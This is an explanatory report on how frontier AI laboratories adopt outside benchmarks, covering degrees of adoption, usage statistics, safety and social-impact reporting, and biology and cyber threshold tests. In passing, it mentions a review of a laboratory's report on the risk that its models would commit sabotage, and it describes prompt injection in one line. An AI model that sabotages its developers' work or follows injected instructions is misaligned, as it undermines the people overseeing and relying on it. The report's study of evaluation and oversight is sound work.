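# Whether frontier AI laboratories adopt third-party benchmarks, and what wins their support for one

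## What a third-party benchmark is and what counts as adopting one

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), quote benchmark scores in most of their release announcements. Many of those benchmarks come from universities, non-profits and other companies. But the laboratories mostly choose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish, so an outsider who wants to influence them with a benchmark needs them to adopt it. Adoption can range from running the benchmark privately to holding back a model because of its score.

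Researchers define "benchmark" in slightly different ways. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines it as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that a community of researchers has adopted it as a shared way to compare methods, so a dataset that nobody uses would not yet count. The first definition suits this report better because it doesn't assume adoption, which is the subject under study. An evaluation is any structured test of a model, and a benchmark is one kind of evaluation.

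### From task to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, illustrates the parts with an invented task. A program's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The model receives the program's code and a description of the flaw, and has to fix it.

A model only produces text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to give it the files, carry out its edits, let it run the program and stop it when time runs out. A grader then checks the work. Here the main grader is a pair of small test programs that try to log in, one with an empty password and the other with no password value at all. The model passes if the repaired program rejects both logins. Anthropic uses separate names for the software that runs and grades the tests and the software that lets the model act. Here "harness" means both, along with the settings (how much time,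 how many attempts, which tools).

Models don't behave the same way on every attempt, so testers usually run each task several times. The simplest score is the average pass rate over all tasks, but testers can also measure how often every attempt succeeds, or how often at least one does. Suppose a model repairs the login flaw in 75% of attempts and gets three independent tries. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The same model can therefore score about 42%, 75% or 98% on the same task, depending on the scoring rule.

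Older benchmarks leave less room for this. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) describes MMLU as about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from physics to accounting. A harness for MMLU needs to do little more than present each question and read the answer.

### Who builds benchmarks and where the scores appear

A third-party benchmark is one that people outside the laboratory design and maintain. Whether a benchmark is third-party depends on which laboratory is using it, so a coding test that OpenAI wrote is third-party for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

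*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers 231 benchmarks that eleven model builders highlighted across 139 releases in 2025, and reports where the benchmarks' authors worked. Of these authors, 43.9% worked in industry, 39.0% at universities, 10.1% at non-profits and 0.4% in government. Because these are shares of authors, a benchmark with a long author list counts for more. "Industry" includes the laboratories themselves, and 36 of the 231 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a model builder that then tested its own model on them. Although few of the authors worked in government, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own cyberattack tests on new models.

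Scores appear mainly in release announcements, system cards and leaderboards. A release announcement is the public post or press release that introduces a new model. A system card, which some laboratories call a model card, is a longer document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A leaderboard is a public table of scores, usually run by the benchmark's maintainers, such as the one the non-profit ARC Prize keeps for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

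Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and none of the 231 benchmarks they studied dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. Builders usually leave those subjects to the cards, so a reader who relied on announcements alone would wrongly conclude that the laboratories ignore safety benchmarks.

### Five degrees of adoption

Adoption, then, is a laboratory's use of a third-party benchmark, and it comes in five degrees:

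1. The laboratory runs the benchmark privately.
2. It reports the result in a system card.
3. It features the result in a release announcement.
4. It ties the result to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model.
5. It lets an outsider run the benchmark and publish the result.

The order is rough, because a laboratory can let outsiders test its models without advertising the benchmark they use, and most of the benchmarks it advertises have nothing to do with thresholds.

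Private use shows that a laboratory found the benchmark worth running, but only the laboratory knows about it. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed benchmark developers, one of whom had posted a safety benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether any model developer was using it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem for readers. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, have no reported score on GPQA Diamond, a popular set of hard science questions, and the public record doesn't show whether their developers skipped the test or ran it and kept the result private.

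Any count of adoption from public documents is therefore a lower bound. The undisclosed part may not be large, at least for safety. The four interviewees in industry told Li and colleagues that they based their safety decisions on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. But the study had only five interviewees, who had worked on subjects like bias, toxicity and mental health, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier laboratory tests for something like skill at cyberattacks.

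A result in a system card is firmer evidence of adoption, because the laboratory has published a number that critics can hold it to. But the number may not have affected any decision, and readers can't always tell how the laboratory got it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the cards often leave out details of method and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them.

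A place in the release announcement adds publicity, and people disagree about how significant that is. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) interprets it generously, assuming that a benchmark chosen independently by several developers carries real weight as evidence of capability. To decide which benchmarks deserved scrutiny, the paper examined the headline tables of five release reports, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two.

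Baack and colleagues are more critical and call these benchmarks "flexible narrative devices". Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In a July 2025 review, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that review. A laboratory also knows its score before it decides whether to advertise it. Inclusion in an announcement is therefore good evidence that the laboratory expects the benchmark to impress people, but rather poor evidence that the benchmark is sound.

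Thresholds are meant to attach consequences to a score. A developer interviewed by Li and colleagues complained that a bad score on a safety benchmark normally has none, and that a good one merely lets a company call its product okay. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the laboratories' own industry body, sets out the usual procedure for thresholds. The laboratory first tests whether a model has crossed one, for instance by giving substantial help with biological weapons. If the model has, the laboratory must apply safeguards, test whether they work, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it trains the model further or releases it.

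When a third-party benchmark feeds into the first step, outsiders' work has some influence over the laboratory's conduct. How much depends on the wording, because the laboratory still runs the test, interprets the result, and writes the threshold, which it can later change. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test of knowledge about pathogens might measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. A laboratory could in good faith interpret a high score either way.

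In the remaining degree of adoption, an outside party runs the test instead of the laboratory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two successive checkpoints (saved versions) of its model Mythos Preview, and the institute ran them on its own cyber tests. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated attack exercises) from beginning to end. Anthropic sells the model but did not produce the score, which removes the most obvious reason to distrust it.

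When developers give outsiders privileged access, they mostly do so under confidential one-off contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of this work, and whether the results are published. Readers may therefore see only one of several outside results.

The list deliberately excludes a common kind of testing, in which outsiders pay to use a model, run their benchmark and post the score. Most outside evaluators have only the access that any ordinary user has, according to Brundage and colleagues. This testing is not adoption because the laboratory has done nothing. If it counted, every laboratory with a public product would have adopted every benchmark that anyone ran on it. Such a test can still put pressure on a laboratory, particularly when a rival scores better, and may lead it to adopt the benchmark later.

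### Three hard cases

When a laboratory revises an academic benchmark, whether the new version counts as third-party for that laboratory depends on who maintains it. OpenAI, for example, had people check tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and released the approved ones as SWE-bench Verified. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, points out that a benchmark is a commitment to maintenance as well as a set of tasks: someone has to correct wrong answers, decide what counts as a pass and say when the test is out of date. If the laboratory does this for the revised version, that version is partly its own, and a high score on it for the laboratory's own model is not a third-party result. The revised version is still an outside benchmark for every other laboratory, and the academic original is still a third-party benchmark for everyone.

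OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built. The definition above depends on who designs and maintains a benchmark, so one that a laboratory funds can still be third-party, provided the laboratory has no say in the tasks. The laboratory's use of it still counts as adoption. But calling the benchmark independent without saying who paid for it would be a mistake. Its adoption is also weak evidence of what wins a laboratory's support, because a laboratory that commissions a test already wanted it.

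In the last case, which is the most common and probably the most troublesome, a laboratory runs an outside benchmark with its own harness. In the login flaw example, one harness gives the model a single attempt, while another lets it make ten, test each one and submit the best. Both laboratories can truthfully report a score on the same benchmark, but the two scores are not comparable. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* warns that the same benchmark name sometimes stands for different harnesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on a common scale, leaves out SWE-bench Verified results obtained with specially built harnesses, partly because a model tuned that closely to one benchmark would get a misleading estimate of its general ability.

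The laboratories can fairly reply that customers use the model inside a harness, often the laboratory's own, and that a bare standard harness may understate what the model can do. On balance, a score of this kind should count as adoption, since the laboratory chose to use the outsiders' tasks. But it has not adopted the builders' way of running them, so unless it also publishes a score under the standard harness, the benchmark no longer provides the comparison it was built for.

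### Benchmarks, independent evaluators and audits

People often confuse three ways a laboratory might involve outsiders. It can adopt a public benchmark, which its own staff can download and run without contacting the builders. It can engage an independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the model itself, often before release. Or it can submit to an audit, in which a qualified outsider examines the company.

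An independent evaluator doesn't have to use a benchmark, though the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. The Frontier Model Forum lists three uses for independent evaluators. They can check the laboratory's own tests by re-running them or reviewing their design. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. They can also supply expertise that the laboratory lacks, for example by designing a custom test in a specialised or classified field. Only some of this work produces a score that anyone could compare with another model's.

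Brundage and colleagues define an audit, by contrast, as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the relevant standards. An auditor might read the minutes of a safety committee and interview staff without ever prompting the model. They cite an early example in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models would commit sabotage. They place this review at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, and they say that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

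None of the three implies another. A laboratory can report many university benchmark results in its announcement without giving any outsider access to an unreleased model. It can also pay a security firm to attack its safeguards for a month, or open its records to an auditor, while ignoring every public benchmark on the subject.

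## How far laboratories use outside benchmarks today

Laboratories rely heavily on outside benchmarks when they advertise what a new model can do. Outsiders play a smaller part in the tests that system cards describe, and many developers publish very little about social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. Three studies support this, but they counted different things in different documents, so their percentages are hard to compare directly.

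### Release announcements

Baack and colleagues made the most detailed count. They chose eleven developers using Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, and the list of notable models in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Seven are American or European (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcement for each of the 139 models that these developers released in 2025. They found no benchmarks for 27 of the models.

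The researchers counted different ways of scoring the same benchmark as one benchmark, unless the test itself was fundamentally different. In the analysis, they also counted the different sizes of a model as one release. Otherwise, a developer that publishes a model in six sizes would seem to have chosen its benchmarks six times.

Developers made or helped to make 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then used them on their own models. The other 195 (84%) were third-party for every developer that featured them, so using outsiders' work is normal, at least for capabilities.

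But 146 of the 231 benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The study's full breakdown implies that only about 17 appeared in releases from six or more of the eleven developers.

Even these figures cover only benchmarks that at least one developer featured, because the researchers started from the announcements. They show that a benchmark featured in one announcement often gets no further, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a laboratory is to feature a new benchmark.

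This has some innocent explanations. More than a quarter of the benchmarks (28.1%) came out during 2025, so other developers had only months to pick them up. About 46 of the 231 test whether a model understands images, sound or video, so they are of no use to developers of text-only models.

The sample also leans towards open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Of the 139 releases, 94 were open-weight, 35 were closed (available only through the developer or its partners) and ten were fully open-source. Of the benchmarks featured with closed models, 23.7% appeared with only one closed model. The equivalent figure for open-weight models was 39.3%, even though there were many more of them to share benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed, so the frontier laboratories probably overlap more in the benchmarks they use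 than the headline figure suggests.

Region explains less of why most benchmarks have only one user, since neither Western nor Chinese developers have settled on a common set. Among Western developers alone, 70.3% of benchmarks had a single user, and among Chinese developers 64.7% did. Both figures exceed the overall 63.2% because a benchmark with one Western and one Chinese user counts as shared overall but as unshared within each group.

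### The few benchmarks that spread

To rank the benchmarks, Baack and colleagues needed a measure that a few prolific developers couldn't dominate. They multiplied the number of developers that featured a benchmark by the number of releases that featured it, and took the square root:

popularity = √(developers × releases)

Suppose nine developers feature benchmark A in a total of 16 releases, and two developers feature benchmark B in 32. A scores √(9 × 16) = 12 and B scores √(2 × 32) = 8. A ranks higher with half as many releases because more developers feature it. More releases also raise a score, so B would match A if the same two developers featured it in 72 releases, since √(2 × 72) = 12.

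AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, ranked first on this measure. It also appeared in the largest share of the announcements analysed, though still less than half (46.8%). The paper's discussion section instead lists GPQA Diamond as the most featured benchmark. The tenth most featured, MMMLU (a translated version of MMLU), appeared in 24.5% of announcements, and the fifteenth, another mathematics competition, in 16.0%.

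The rankings of seven of the most popular benchmarks differ a good deal between groups of developers and models:

| Benchmark | Subject | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
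| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

LiveCodeBench ranked third overall, but first among open-weight models and fourteenth among closed ones. It is the clearest example of how the overall rank can mislead, since third place is little evidence of whether OpenAI or Anthropic favors it. Support for AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified is much more consistent across the two groups.

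Developers that use the same benchmark may disagree about what it measures. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer who compared two models' "reasoning" scores could be comparing a programming test with a set of science questions.

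Wide use of a benchmark does not guarantee that anyone has checked a given score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

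The single party may be an outsider, so the 98.2% is not the share of developers' claims that nobody has confirmed. The collection also includes nearly 6,000 models, most of them presumably too obscure for many people to test twice. The disagreement between scores is more worrying, because it concerns results that more than one organisation thought worth producing. Readers usually can't find the cause, since 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

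### Benchmarks that laboratories make themselves

The share of outside work in the announcements may be shrinking. For benchmarks released in 2025, 49.3% of authors worked in industry and 33.0% at universities, compared with 43.9% and 39.0% for the whole collection. The shift is sharper for the benchmarks that Western developers featured. For those released in 2025, 64.5% of authors worked in industry and 27.9% at universities.

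A benchmark with an industry author may still come from outside the laboratory that uses it, either from a rival or from a company that trains no frontier models. The 36 benchmarks that laboratories built themselves are more direct evidence of in-house benchmarking. OpenAI featured ten of its own. These 36 tend to be newer, with 52.8% dating from 2025, compared with 28.1% of the whole collection.

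Baack and colleagues interpret this as a decline in independent benchmarks, which could well be right, but a single year of announcements can't establish it. Laboratories can feature their own benchmarks as soon as they finish them, while outside benchmarks need time to get noticed. In-house benchmarks would therefore look newer than outside ones in any year, even if laboratories weren't making more of them. A similar count of announcements from 2023 would settle the question.

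### System cards and safety tests

The announcements featured no safety benchmarks, not even one for resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make a model misbehave. Evidence on safety testing therefore has to come from the system cards.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation in 75 public cards from frontier developers to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 came from outside, or slightly more than two per card on average.

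The share of tests in the laboratories' cards that use outside benchmarks could be higher or lower than 32%, because the study sorts evaluations by who carried them out, not by who wrote the questions. If a laboratory's own staff ran a virology test that a non-profit had written, the evaluation would presumably count as internal, although the laboratory had adopted a third-party benchmark. Some of the outside evaluations may not have used a benchmark at all.

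The figure is better evidence of how often laboratories let someone else do the testing, which is not very often. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards. Brundage and colleagues name the main private evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often specialise in particular risks. A few government bodies also test models, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participation is voluntary, and few developers take part.

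*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that many of the laboratories' safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage dangerous capabilities, provide for third-party evaluation "where appropriate". This wording lets each laboratory decide when outside evaluation is appropriate, though some laws and codes have begun to address it too. Most outside evaluators have worked without access to a laboratory's live internal systems, so they can test a model but have difficulty judging whether the company's safeguards and practices are adequate.

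Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Overall, the evaluators' money came from a small, recurring set of charitable, corporate and government sources. The researchers found the funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had picked evaluators at random. Several evaluators that look separate in the cards may therefore depend on the same funder, though this doesn't prove that any funder influenced a result.

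The mapping includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it can only understate the financial ties. It is harder to guess how nondisclosure affects the 68%, because laboratories may leave out both internal and outside tests, and nobody outside the companies knows which they omit more often.

### Social impacts

The scarcity is greatest in the third area. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models, and 248 other sources such as research papers and leaderboards. The paper calls these 248 third-party sources, although only 211 came wholly from third parties, while 17 came from the developers themselves and 20 mixed the two.

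The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 if it didn't cover the subject and 1 if it gave a vague assurance, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 if it gave concrete results but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly.

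Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. The comparison is rather unfair to developers, because the researchers found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but included developers' reports whether or not they covered the subjects. A paper about bias will naturally cover bias in more detail than a general report on a new model. The developers' low score is still informative by itself, because it is below the score for a vague assurance.

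The averages for individual developers vary by subject:

| Average score (0 to 3) | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Privacy | Environmental costs | Labelling and moderation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
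| All industry | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The four large companies score above the industry average on sensitive content and bias, so smaller developers that report almost nothing pull down the overall figure. Still, Meta is the only one of the four to average at least 2 on any subject, and it does so only on environmental costs.

These scores don't directly measure the adoption of outside benchmarks, since a developer could earn a 2 with either an academic bias test or one of its own. But a 0 means that it reported no evaluation, and so no outside benchmark. The scores therefore set an upper limit on public adoption, which is very low for privacy. Even with a benchmark, outsiders couldn't investigate some of the other subjects without information from the company. No set of test questions will reveal how much electricity a company used to train its model or what it paid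 its moderators.

Reuel and colleagues also report that developers' coverage has declined. The evidence of a decline is strong for environmental costs, where the average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The evidence is weaker for bias. Meta earned full marks for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 and only 1 for Llama 4, but the average across all developers rose in the last quarter of the study to its highest level since early 2023. There are so few models in a quarter that one or two careful reports can change the average substantially.

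### Why developers leave social impacts out

To find out why the coverage is so thin, the researchers interviewed people who build or evaluate models at companies and non-profits. One company interviewee said that such evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company interviewee also mentioned compliance, and the wish to know about risks before deciding whether to accept them.

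Fear of bad publicity encourages companies to test for toxic language, because they understand that an offensive answer can damage their reputation. This may be why sensitive content gets the most consistent coverage. But according to one interviewee, the same fear keeps companies from reporting anything about the environment. Another said that their side of the industry was playing down bias in the current political climate.

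Other interviewees described practical obstacles. Many of these subjects have no good tests, and designing them takes a long time. Some kinds of bias depend so much on context that a general test may miss them. Smaller organisations lack staff for the work, and a developer that rents its computers may be unable to calculate its emissions because the supplier won't reveal where the data centre is.

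Both kinds of explanation are probably true, but for different subjects. Developers can plausibly say that they don't know how to measure privacy risks or the treatment of moderators, but not environmental costs, which many of them reported in 2022 and then stopped reporting. A new benchmark might help with privacy risks and the treatment of moderators. The obstacle to reporting environmental costs is that developers would rather not publish them.

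The researchers conducted only a few interviews, each lasting about half an hour, in September 2025, and offer them as context for the scores, not as a representative survey. Anonymity presumably made the interviewees franker, but it means readers cannot check whether the most quotable remarks came from a frontier laboratory. The researchers also disclose that some of the paper's co-authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the study, although they applied the same procedure to every model and evaluation.

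### Comparing the three counts

The studies differ in what they counted as well as in where they looked:

| Study | Documents | What it counted | Main result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baack and colleagues | Announcements of 139 models, 2025 | Benchmarks featured | 84% came wholly from outside the developers that used them | System cards |
| *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* | 75 system cards | Evaluations, by who carried them out | 32% came from outside | Undisclosed tests and funding |
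| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developer reports and 248 other sources | Detail of reporting on seven social impacts | Developers averaged 0.72 out of 3 | Who wrote the developers' tests |

Much of the fall from 84% to 32% could come from the change in definition. If a laboratory downloads GPQA Diamond and runs it in-house, the first study counts that as using an outside benchmark, while the second would probably count it as an internal evaluation. Reclassifying the 519 evaluations by who wrote the tasks might considerably narrow the gap between capabilities and safety.

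There is still good reason to think that laboratories use outside benchmarks less in safety work. Their announcements, where they choose what to bring to the public's attention, included no safety benchmarks. Outsiders carried out a minority of the evaluations reported in the cards, and the same few organisations did much of that work.

Social impacts rank last because there is often no evaluation of them to classify. This ranking is fairly secure for privacy and for labelling and moderation work, which score close to zero. It is less secure for bias and sensitive content, which Google and Meta cover about as well as many developers cover anything outside capabilities. Reuel and colleagues excluded laboratories' joint work with METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because it dealt with other dangers, such as biological weapons. The low scores in their study therefore do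 not show that laboratories neglect safety testing in general.

None of the three studies measures how often a score on an outside benchmark led a laboratory to add safeguards or delay a release. A laboratory could feature thirty such benchmarks in an announcement without any of them affecting what it did with the model.

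## Which evaluations laboratories want

Laboratories have four main reasons to run a test that outsiders built. They may want to show progress on an ability they sell, decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, find faults while the model is still in training, or answer critics and regulators. A benchmark that helps with none of these will probably go unused, even if it is well made.

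The sales motive is the easiest to observe. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it called the model the best to date for software engineering and published customers' praise alongside its benchmark claims. In the long capabilities chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, many of the tests cover work that companies pay for, such as coding, legal analysis and handling office documents.

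In biology, a laboratory's interest in sales can conflict with caution. xAI, publishing under the name SpaceXAI, promoted its model's results on a benchmark from the company LatchBio. In the same post, it argued that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping someone do harm. That may be right, but a company that sells to biologists has a commercial reason to favor tests that reward helpfulness.

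Laboratories define the thresholds in their safety policies in words, so they need evaluations to measure whether a model has reached them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. That description does not specify which test to use or what score would meet the threshold.

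*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) explains that developers also run benchmarks throughout training, because a quick, cheap test gives them frequent signals of how the model is doing. Anthropic once misread such a result. Its staff ran BBQ, an outside test of social bias, and were pleased that some models had a bias score of zero. One of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. As of 2026, Anthropic still reports BBQ results.

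Laboratories may use many third-party benchmarks internally without publishing the scores. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic shared scores on 212 benchmarks with METR, far more than the system card reports. It did not say how many of those benchmarks were made by third parties.

Critics and regulators often care more about who runs a test than about its questions. A company's own score on a bias test won't reassure people who already distrust the company. Anthropic has argued for a system of third-party testing to examine issues such as election integrity, discrimination and threats to national security. It also uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with Californian and European rules.

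### Biology and cyber tests in system cards

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the clearest current example of an outside benchmark that is used in a threshold decision. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, built the 322-question test with the Center for AI Safety. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, a typical question presents an experiment, often with an image, and the model has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The answers are hard to find by searching the web.

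Anthropic uses the VCT, along with other automated tests and expert judgement, to assess CB-1. It considers a score notable if it is at or above the human experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold.

That score can hardly have changed the decision, though, because Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities and put the matching safeguards in place, and Mythos 5 had scored 59%. The VCT now mostly confirms a decision that Anthropic made some time ago.

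The open question at Anthropic is whether a model has crossed the next threshold, CB-2, which means it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. To help answer it, Anthropic went to Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, which supplied two tests. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and Dyno can compare its results with those of 57 skilled people who have taken the challenge since 2018. In the other, the model predicts which altered versions of a virus's protein shell will still work. Anthropic's pass mark on the shell test was to do better than a standard protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. But the test was only part of the evidence, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, chiefly because experts who worked with it found that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

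Other laboratories use the VCT too. SecureBio ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Google reported results on a version of the VCT for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. xAI lists the VCT in its card for Grok 4.6. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI places its biology and cyber tests within its own safety framework, as part of an assessment of abilities that people could use for good or harm.

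Laboratories' reports on the same test are not always comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three laboratories' reports against a list of details that a reader would need. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no more than 5 of the 19 applicable details for any test, even counting those it gave only partly. OpenAI gave 11 of 20 for one test in its o3 report. The paper also found that developers reported results on different versions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

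Laboratories have used LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, less consistently. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was based partly on LAB-Bench, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model. By February 2026, Anthropic was using the LAB-Bench questions about scientific figures to test how well Claude Opus 4.6 understands images (*System Card*, 2026). The three automated tests for CB-1 in September 2026 did not include LAB-Bench. xAI still lists it under biological and chemical capabilities for Grok 4.6.

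Cybench, a collection of tasks from hacking competitions, is absent from the cyber capability tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card and in xAI's card for Grok 4.6, probably because models got too good at it. Newer cyber tests tend to use real software. For instance, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, in which a model attacks real systems with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, so the test can still distinguish between future models.

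Anthropic's cyber evaluation results affect what customers can do. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters that block cyberattack requests, and accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests.

### What laboratories have asked for

Laboratories occasionally announce what they want. The best-known request came from Anthropic, which offered on 1 July 2024 to pay outsiders to build evaluations (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*, 2024). Digital Trends quoted the company's claim that demand for good safety evaluations "is outpacing the supply".

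The company named three priorities. It wanted tests for its AI Safety Levels, covering dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own. It also wanted measures of advanced abilities and broader safety, including scientific skill, performance in many languages and effects on society. Finally, it wanted tools that make evaluations easier to build, such as software that would let a biologist write one without coding.

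According to AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024), Anthropic wanted tests hard enough to measure the abilities at its third and fourth safety levels, with questions the model had not seen in training. It also wanted practical tasks and trials with people, not only multiple-choice questions. Its most demanding criterion was that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident.

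Successful applicants would spend a few weeks on a pilot. The Stack reported that Anthropic would then either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished evaluation. Builders could distribute or sell their work to others, including governments and rival laboratories. The offer is good for builders because a company that has agreed to buy a test will presumably run it.

BigDATAwire (2024) wrote that the main purpose was to let Anthropic show that its models were the best in the industry. That may explain the interest in scientific and language skills, but not the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, because companies don't advertise high scores on those.

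The reports from July 2024 came too early to show who won funding, and it isn't clear which later tests, if any, the request produced. But Anthropic's 2026 card includes several tests of the kind the company had requested. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks in which the model must plan a whole process, and Dyno's RNA test has a human comparison group. The trials with people have stayed smaller than Anthropic imagined in 2024, when it spoke of regular trials with thousands of participants. A planning exercise in the 2026 card paired five biologists with experts in using language models.

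Even experienced evaluation builders have struggled to meet the hardest requirement, which is that a good score reflects real-world capability. In one SecureBio test, a model must design DNA fragments that could assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a real laboratory.

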